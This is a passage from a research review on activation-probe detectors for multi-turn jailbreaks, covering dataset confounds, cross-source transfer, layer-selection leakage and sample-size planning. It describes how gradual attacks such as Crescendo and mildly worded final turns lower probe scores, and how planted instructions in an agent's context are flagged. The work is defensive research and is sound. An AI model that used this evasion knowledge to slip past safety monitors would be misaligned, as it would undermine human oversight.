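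Path length has a weakness, which is that it can only grow as turns accumulate. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the features after noticing that it let the classifier exploit conversation length. But the turn number is still available, because dividing the total path length by the average step length gives exactly $t-1$. The turn number would be useful to the classifier, since the first openly adversarial turn comes on average 81% of the way through the synthetic attacks.

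Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, show how large this effect can be. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and represented each message with a text-embedding model instead of the target's activations. A classifier then predicted whether each attack had succeeded from the shape of the path its messages traced through embedding space, with an AUROC of 0.991. Failed attacks used all eight permitted turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average, so the classifier could mostly rely on the number of turns. Removing the turn count from its inputs changed nothing, because path length served as a proxy. When they cut every conversation to its first six turns and discarded the shorter ones, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

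Kulkarni's result may have a different cause. *PsychoPass* compares successful attacks with failed ones, not with benign conversations, and its drop partly reflects the loss of the many attacks that succeeded early. But some signal remained at equal length, and a similar test would measure how much of the gain from 76.2% to 93.8% would remain.

A threshold on path length alone caught 99% to 100% of attacks in Kulkarni's combined test set, but it also flagged 29% to 62% of benign conversations. The activation vector keeps these false alarms down.

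How the turns were labelled mattered even more. The synthetic data label each turn as benign, pivoting (steering towards a harmful request without making one) or adversarial. When Kulkarni instead gave every turn its conversation's label, the detector caught every attack but also flagged 50% to 59% of benign conversations. This is expected, because those labels mark an attacker's innocent opening questions as adversarial.

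### Leaving out a source

The best evidence on what refitting repairs comes from Kulkarni's other experiments, which use three sources of conversations: the synthetic set, real users' conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M with at least seven user turns, and SafeDialBench, a benchmark that contains only attacks. For each of four models, Kulkarni trained probes on two sources and tested them on the one left out. The last row shows results for training on all three sources.

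| Source left out of training and used for testing | Attacks detected | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 0% | none in the source |
| None (test on all three) | 85–89% | 2–4% |

Every transfer to a new source failed. The detector flagged every real conversation when its training data included none, and it missed every SafeDialBench attack when trained on both synthetic and real conversations. The final-turn directions of Husieva and Alvarez also lost accuracy on new attack frameworks, but far less, perhaps because their experiments kept the target models and benign data the same.

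Including real conversations in training removes most of the false alarms. Detectors trained only on synthetic data flagged 99.1% of benign LMSYS conversations, while those trained on a mix of synthetic and real data flagged 5–7%. According to Kulkarni, a mix with 25% real data is enough for most of the improvement. For a new model, a sample of its ordinary traffic is therefore more useful than a more sophisticated detector.

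The mixed detector for Qwen 2.5 32B caught 55.3% of attacks in real traffic from LMSYS, compared with 95.5% of synthetic attacks and all of SafeDialBench's. Its overall detection rate was still 89.4% because only 166 of the 963 attacks in the combined test set come from LMSYS. The reported overall false positive rate of 2.4% looks too low. The paper's rates for the separate sources (2.0% of 200 synthetic conversations and 5.4% of 634 real ones) imply about 4.6%.

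OpenAI's moderation system labeled the LMSYS data one message at a time, so an "attack" there is any conversation with a flagged message. Many of these are probably blunt requests rather than gradual manipulation. The LMSYS figures therefore measure how the detector performs on real traffic, but not how it would handle a patient multi-turn attack.

### Harm or the generator's style

SafeDialBench is the clearest case where a detector may have learned to recognise a dataset's style instead of attacks. Detection rose from 0% without the benchmark in the training data to 99.5% or 100% with 300 of its conversations included. All 300 were attacks, and the test had no benign conversations in the same style, so a classifier that recognised only the style would score as well as one that had learned to detect seven new attack strategies.

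DART's results raise a similar suspicion. In MT-AgentRisk, the harm is supposed to emerge only when several permissible requests combine, yet DART often crossed its threshold on the first one. A detector that separates the classes that early must be using something in the opening message, which might be a real hint of what the user wants or a difference in how the benchmark's harmful and benign tasks open. The problem is clearer on ActorBreaker. Choosing a layer by AUROC alone could select one that scored well by reacting to the opening turn, even though ActorAttack is designed to start with an innocent question.

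DART also tested which texts trigger a probe direction fitted to injection attacks. It inserted different texts into an agent's context and recorded how often the probe flagged them.

| Inserted text | Average score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless story | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless instruction, worded like an injection | +8.6 | 98% |
| Malicious instruction | +21.5 | 100% |

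At its threshold, the probe detects planted instructions almost regardless of what they ask for. This is still useful for an agent reading a web page, because the page shouldn't contain instructions for the agent. It's no use in a chat, where the user is supposed to give instructions.

Some information about harm was also present. Malicious instructions scored higher than harmless ones. When the team held the wording of the injection fixed, they could still separate malicious goals from harmless ones that also had effects outside the agent, with a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But the signal was much weaker when an agent misbehaved without a planted instruction. On Agent-SafetyBench, refitted directions had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models, and a non-linear classifier did no better.

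Large training sets don't solve this problem if each class comes from a single source. X-Teaming generated all 30,695 attack conversations in XGuard-Train, the main dataset in *SafeDream*, and GPT-4o generated the benign conversations, so a probe could tell the two apart by style.

Kulkarni's synthetic data are better in this respect. One model, Qwen3 235B, wrote both the attacks and the benign conversations, and the benign ones deliberately discuss hacking and security. A classifier trained on word frequencies from the same three sources also did worse than one using activations, catching 95.1% of attacks but flagging 58.6% of benign conversations. But Qwen3 had different instructions for each class, and the attack instructions asked for a subtle, gradual pivot from useful questions to a harmful goal. The detector may have learned to recognise that pattern. Real conversations also change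 direction for innocent reasons, which could be why the detector flagged almost all of them until some were added to its training data.

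## Tests that separate the effect of history from the wording of the last turn

A refitted probe's high score on conversations doesn't explain why the single-turn probe failed on them. Earlier turns may have changed the activations at the last message, or the attacker may have worded that message so mildly that the probe would have missed it even without the history. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change the history and the wording one at a time. Husieva and Alvarez made some of these changes, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues, but the two studies got conflicting results from a change they both made.

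### What each condition changes

Husieva and Alvarez gave the target model four versions of its input at every turn of an attack: the full history, the current message alone, the original goal after harmless filler turns, and the whole conversation joined into a single user message. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the final response the same and compared the full conversation before it with three alternatives: the history joined into one user message, the history with the model's earlier responses hidden, and the attack's objective alone, written as a direct request.

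| Condition | Earlier turns | Last user message |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The attack | The attacker's |
| Final turn alone | None | The attacker's |
| One message | The attack, without turn boundaries | The attacker's |
| Masked responses | The attacker's messages only | The attacker's |
| Goal after filler | Harmless | The original goal |
| Direct objective | None | The original goal |

A comparison isolates one cause only if the two rows differ in a single column. The full history and the final turn alone differ only in history. Comparing the goal after filler with the goal alone shows how placing the same request later in a conversation affects the probe's score. But the goal after filler and the full attack differ in both columns, so either the history or the wording of the last turn could explain a gap between them.

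Husieva and Alvarez generally saw AUROC drop without the history, which is evidence that the wording of the last turn isn't the whole explanation. But the drop doesn't rule out that history can hurt a probe's performance, because neither study tested the original goal after the attack's own turns.

That missing condition matters. Let $s(m,h)$ be the probe's score for message $m$ after history $h$, with $g$ for the original goal, $a$ for the attacker's last message and $\varnothing$ for no history. The total change from the plain prompt to the attack splits into a history effect and a wording effect:

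$$s(a,h)-s(g,\varnothing)=\big[s(g,h)-s(g,\varnothing)\big]+\big[s(a,h)-s(g,h)\big].$$

Changing the wording first gives a different split:

$$s(a,h)-s(g,\varnothing)=\big[s(a,\varnothing)-s(g,\varnothing)\big]+\big[s(a,h)-s(a,\varnothing)\big].$$

Suppose the explicit request scores 4 alone and 3 after the attack's earlier turns, while the attacker's vaguer final message scores −1 alone and 1 after those turns. The total drop is 3 points, from 4 to 1. Changing the history first attributes 1 point of the drop to history and 2 to wording. Changing the wording first attributes 5 points to wording, and adding the history then raises the score by 2. Both splits are correct, because history lowers the score of the explicit request but raises that of the vague message, which depends on earlier messages for its meaning. A researcher who only removed the history from the attacker's message would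 see the 2-point difference and conclude that history helps the probe. The result of Husieva and Alvarez could have arisen this way.

### Joining, masking and restating a Crescendo attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues joined the history into one user message, which removed the markers that identify earlier text as the assistant's own. The share of response tokens classified as harmful was nearly the same as in the full conversation. They infer that the models don't give more weight to assistant messages than to the same text in a user prompt.

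The model with circuit breakers still complied with four of the five joined conversations and refused the one about modifying a firearm. So a multi-turn attack can be joined into a single turn and keep both its low harmfulness scores and its effect on the model. The team notes that this isn't a practical jailbreak, because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation too.

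The masking experiment kept the conversation but prevented the final response from attending to the model's earlier ones. This clearly raised the harmful share in the methamphetamine conversation, but not in all the others. But a small effect is weak evidence that earlier responses don't matter. The paper describes the mask only as a break between the earlier responses and the final one, so the user's later messages may still have attended to those responses and passed the same information on indirectly. The user's messages may also name the subject. In the petrol-bomb conversation, the user names it one message before the last, so hiding the model's responses doesn't remove the topic.

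The direct objective raised the harmful share in every conversation, but it both removes the attack's history and replaces a mild question with an explicit demand, so it can't separate their effects. Placing the explicit objective after the Crescendo history, just before the same response, would separate them. If the harmful share stayed low, the history would be responsible, but if it rose to the level seen with the direct objective alone, the mild wording would be responsible for the original low share.

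### Why the studies disagree about joined conversations

Husieva and Alvarez, by contrast, found that joining the conversation into one message generally lowered AUROC. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

One difference between the studies is which tokens they read. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the tokens of a long response whose text never changed. Most of those tokens follow a good deal of identical response text, which may outweigh a change of format further back. Husieva and Alvarez read one token at the end of the last user message, with the altered history directly before that message. Joining the turns could plausibly affect that token more.

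The two papers also use different measures. The share of harmful tokens above a fixed boundary doesn't measure how benign conversations score, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't include any. Suppose four attacks score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four benign conversations score −3, −2, −1 and 0. If joining the turns leaves the attack scores unchanged and raises every benign score by 3, a filter with a threshold of zero still catches all the attacks, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.72. Both papers would then be right about what they measured. A share that is already near zero also can't fall much further.

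The probes were also fitted on different data. Husieva and Alvarez computed their final-turn direction from conversations produced by the attack frameworks, so the full history presumably matched the format of the fitting data, while the joined version didn't. The unfamiliar format could therefore explain a loss of AUROC. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifiers on single exchanges, so the training format gave separate turns no such advantage.

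The type of classifier may matter less for this conflict, but it can considerably change results at a fixed boundary. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) trained probes on broad single-prompt data and tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. Across five models, difference-of-means probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network, fitted to the same activations, flagged fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

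Joining the turns had nearly the same small effect on all five attacks. Random variation wouldn't easily produce that, so the small sample is the least convincing explanation. The more serious limitation is that all five were successful Crescendo attacks, so the finding may not extend to ActorAttack or X-Teaming.

The fitting data and the missing benign conversations seem the most likely reasons, since either could produce both findings even if joining the turns affected user and response tokens equally. Researchers could check this by running the same attacks and benign dialogues in both formats, probing both token positions, and fitting a separate direction for each format. If the joined version still had a lower AUROC with its own direction, the effect of turn boundaries would not be due only to a mismatch with the format used for fitting.

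### Freezing the probe before it reaches a conversation

Neither study was designed to test whether a complete single-turn detector still works in dialogue. Such a test has to freeze everything that could be tuned to the conversations, including the direction, layer, token position, pooling rule and threshold.

Schwarz's procedure for single prompts is a good example to follow. Schwarz fit a difference-of-means probe on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then used another 100 of each to choose the layer with the highest AUROC and set the threshold. The threshold was the fifth percentile of the harmful scores, so the probe catches about 95% of harmful prompts. Schwarz then applied the probe unchanged to the matched pairs.

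Of these choices, the layer is the easiest to forget to fix before testing. A researcher might compute AUROC on the conversations at every layer and report the best one, without noticing that this uses the test labels to select the probe. The reported transfer is then too high for two reasons. The best layer's score is partly due to chance, and that layer may also suit conversations better than the layer selected on single prompts, which is the one a filter built only from single prompts would use.

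Choosing the layer with the highest estimated AUROC can produce a large error by chance alone. Suppose that a probe's true AUROC is 0.80 at every layer and that each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.044. The highest of eight estimates would average about 0.86, and the highest of 32 about 0.89. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured it for neural networks trained on recordings of brain activity. With $M_s$ for the performance of a probe at layer $s$, and $\hat s$ for the layer that does best on validation data, they define the selection penalty as

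$$\pi=\max_s M_s^{\text{test}}-M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}}.$$

The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model and task and reached 0.191 in one. In 9 of the 36, choosing the layer on test scores reversed the sign of the gap between the best layer and the output layer. The validation and test data came from the same benchmarks, so the penalty could be larger when the validation data are single prompts and the test data are conversations.

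A confidence interval computed after picking the best of many layers doesn't correct for that selection. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on interventions in tool-calling models, warns that its own intervals for selected layers have this limitation. For one model, the validation set contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios.

Several rules choose the layer from the training data alone. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training set. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) proposes taking the earliest layer $l$ that satisfies

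$$\mathrm{AUROC}(l)-0.5\ \ge\ 0.95\,\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}-0.5\big).$$

If the best layer reaches 0.98 on held-out single prompts, this rule picks the first layer to reach 0.956. The paper uses this rule to favour early layers because probes on middle layers tended to generalise better than probes on later ones.

Rules of this kind remove the leak but can still lead to a poor choice of layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), using ordinary validation data to select a layer of Llama 3.3 70B for one lie-detection probe led to layer 4, which had an AUROC of 0.645 on one evaluation. Using role-play data instead led to layer 22, which raised the AUROC to 0.862. On another evaluation, though, switching from layer 4 to layer 22 lowered the AUROC from 0.520 to 0.170.

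The benign prompts used to select a layer can matter just as much. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained harmfulness probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer on English data was 13 when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and 23 when they came from XSTest. For Aya-Expanse-8B, the best layers were 3 and 20, respectively. The earlier layers were apparently enough to detect surface differences between datasets, but the harder distinction needed more processing. Researchers testing transfer to dialogue should therefore choose the layer using single prompts that include hard negatives.

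In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well it classified generic questions within the conversations they were studying. This leak could exaggerate the stability of generic questions, but it can't easily explain the reversals on questions about the conversation's own subject. Those questions played no part in the choice, and the reversals also appeared at most other layers.

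Neither of the two studies of multi-turn attacks chose its layer by performance on the attack conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues fixed one layer per model, and Husieva and Alvarez report the median AUROC over eight layers. Using the median keeps one layer's chance high score from inflating the result, but it includes early layers that nobody would use in a filter, so it may understate how well a probe would do at a layer chosen well on single-turn data.

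### Which conversations to score

The central comparison should hold the request fixed. Researchers can take topic-matched harmful and benign goals, such as those in JailbreakBench, and put both members of a pair after the same history. Each pair would appear in four contexts:

- alone, as a single prompt
- after filler turns on an unrelated subject
- after a benign conversation about the request's own subject
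- after the earlier turns of an actual attack on the harmful goal

The filler turns test the effect of position and length. The on-topic conversation is needed because Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality reversed only for questions related to the dialogue. The attack's own turns test whether an attacker's history has a larger effect than a benign one on the same subject. An explicit request might seem abrupt after some of these histories, but the benign request paired with it would be just as abrupt.

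The same probe should also score the attacker's real last message with and without its history. The benign comparison here should be a dialogue with similar length and changes of subject that ends in a legitimate request. An ordinary goal is unsuitable because an attacker's message may differ from it in tone as well as intent. Estimating false alarms in use requires a separate set of ordinary traffic. Schwarz had language models generate matched requests from written criteria, then reviewed every pair by hand. Matched dialogues need at least as much care, because one that copies an attack too closely may no longer be harmless.

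To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers can rewrite each harmful goal as a single self-contained message in the attacker's style. People who see only that message should still judge it harmful. If they don't, a low probe score is not an error. The benign goals must be rewritten in the same style, so that style doesn't reveal the label.

The single-turn baseline must use benign examples as difficult as those in the multi-turn test. In Schwarz's experiment, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the 70 matched pairs, even though no conversation was involved. If researchers measured single-prompt performance against Alpaca and conversational performance against matched dialogues, they would wrongly attribute this entire drop to the conversation. Balani and Panda found a similar problem with translation. On Qwen2.5-7B, their probes kept an AUROC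 of at least 0.977 in every language when the harmless prompts were easy, but scored 0.561 in Amharic with XSTest.

A text-only classifier shows how much of the result depends on activations. Schwarz trained two, one on single words and word pairs and the other on sequences of three to five characters, with the same data splits and threshold rule as the probes. Both classifiers also lost performance on the matched pairs. In a conversation test, one copy should receive the last message and another the full dialogue. The test should also check simpler cues such as prompt length. Using length alone, Balani and Panda got an AUROC of 0.688 on their easy data and 0.534 on XSTest.

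Formatting errors can also look like an effect of history. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that accidentally inserted the start-of-text token twice. With this error, the probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance. Fixing the error changed both the AUROC and the selected layer. Researchers should therefore format single prompts and conversations with the same template code and inspect the resulting tokens.

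### The refitted probe as a ceiling

A low score for the frozen probe is hard to interpret without knowing how well a better direction could do. Refitting a probe to conversations measures this. The refitted probe should first use the same layer and token as the frozen probe, so that only the direction changes, and then a layer chosen on its own training conversations. Schwarz found that training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, although the original probes had done badly on the same kind of data.

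The refitted probe needs stricter data splits than the frozen one because it is trained on attacks. No goal should appear in both the training and test data. Husieva and Alvarez made 20 attempts per goal with each framework, and a random split of such conversations would put attempts at the same goal in both sets.

A leaky split can lower the score as well as inflate it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* gives an example with pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%. Topic-matched goals are also similar texts with opposite labels, so both members of a pair belong on the same side of the split.

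The ceiling should be measured twice for each attack family. For Crescendo, for example, one probe would be trained on Crescendo and tested on new Crescendo goals, and another would be trained on the other families and tested on Crescendo. If only the first ceiling is high, the refitted probe may have learned to recognise Crescendo's writing style. Refitted probes should also be compared with the refitted text-only classifier. If a probe does no better than the classifier, the comparison gives no evidence that activations add anything.

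Researchers should report AUROC and the share of pairs ranked in the right order, along with the error rates at the frozen threshold and after resetting it on goals outside the test set. Schwarz's results show why ranking alone isn't enough. The probes scored the harmful request above its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs, but scores for different topics overlapped. Even after Schwarz reset the threshold using other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%.

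### What each view predicts

The table gives the results that each view predicts for the frozen probe's AUROC, except in the last row, which concerns the refitted probe.

| Comparison | The signal stays readable | History makes harm look benign | The probe learned wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal after filler, compared with goal alone | About the same | The same or slightly lower | About the same |
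| Goal after on-topic talk or attack turns, compared with goal alone | About the same | Lower, especially after attack turns | About the same |
| Attacker's last message with its history, compared with the message alone | Higher | Lower, unless the message depends on the history for its meaning | Low in both cases |
| Reworded single prompt, compared with plain goal | About the same | About the same | As low as the real attack |
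| Refitted probe, compared with frozen probe | Slightly better | Much better if the direction moved, no better if the distinction disappeared | Much better, but mainly on familiar attack families |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative, because one changes only the history and the other only the wording. The third row is easier to misread, because the same history can give a vague message meaning and also lower the scores of explicit requests.

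If error rates change but AUROC doesn't, that would suggest the signal is still readable, but it would also mean that a filter with the original threshold doesn't transfer. A mixed result seems likely. For example, rewording might explain most of the loss on ActorAttack, which approaches its goal indirectly, while history might explain more of the loss on Crescendo. This is another reason to report attack families separately.

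To test the claim of Bullwinkel and colleagues as well, researchers would have to add the response tokens as a second reading position.

### How many goals the test needs

Small test sets can hide effects large enough to matter. A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate variance of an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_1$ harmful and $n_0$ harmless examples:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0},$$

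$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Medical researchers use this method to plan studies. For example, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of lung injury, used it to check that 193 patients would give a precise enough estimate. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that, for 40 sets of drug-discovery results, this method's standard errors agreed closely with those of a method that uses the full data. The largest differences came from sets with only 8 and 16 positive examples.

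With $A=0.80$ and 50 examples in each class, the size of Husieva and Alvarez's set of test goals, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The variance is

$$\frac{0.16+49(0.0267)+49(0.0711)}{2500}=0.00198,$$

so the standard error is 0.0445 and the 95% interval is about ±0.09. An observed AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with anything from 0.71 to 0.89. Error rates are just as uncertain. If the probe misses 5 of 50 harmful requests, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 4% to 21%.

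What matters for transfer is the difference between two AUROCs, such as the one for requests alone and the one for the same requests after a conversation. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives its variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_1-A_2)=\mathrm{Var}(A_1)+\mathrm{Var}(A_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_1,A_2).$$

Using the same requests in both conditions makes the covariance positive, because a request that scores unusually high alone will probably also score high after a conversation. The next table shows how much this helps if both AUROCs are near 0.80. Its last two columns assume correlations of 0 and 0.8 between the two estimates.

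| Goals per class | 95% interval for one AUROC | For a difference, correlation 0 | For a difference, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.09 | ±0.12 | ±0.06 |
| 100 | ±0.06 | ±0.09 | ±0.04 |
| 200 | ±0.04 | ±0.06 | ±0.03 |
| 500 | ±0.03 | ±0.04 | ±0.02 |

With separate sets of 50 goals, history could lower AUROC by 0.10 and the confidence interval for the difference would still include zero. To narrow that interval to ±0.05, researchers would need about 300 goals per class if the two AUROC estimates were uncorrelated, but only about 60 if their correlation were 0.8. The correlation will probably be lower when the wording changes along with the history, so tests that use the attacker's own messages would need more goals than tests that use plain requests.

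Running more attacks on the same goals helps much less than adding goals. The Hanley–McNeil formula treats every example as independent, and *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis, warns that it may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Attempts at one harmful goal have the same problem. For an average score, $m$ attempts per goal with a correlation of $\rho$ between them reduce the effective number of examples by a factor of

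$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

With 20 attempts at each of 50 goals and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same goal, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 10.5, so 1,000 conversations carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. This calculation is for a simple average, but a similar loss applies to AUROC.

The standard remedy is to resample goals with replacement, keeping each goal together with its benign partner, attempts and contexts, and recompute every comparison. Repeating this several thousand times gives an interval that reflects the number of distinct goals. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful goals, so researchers would probably have to write more goals to get separate results for three attack families.
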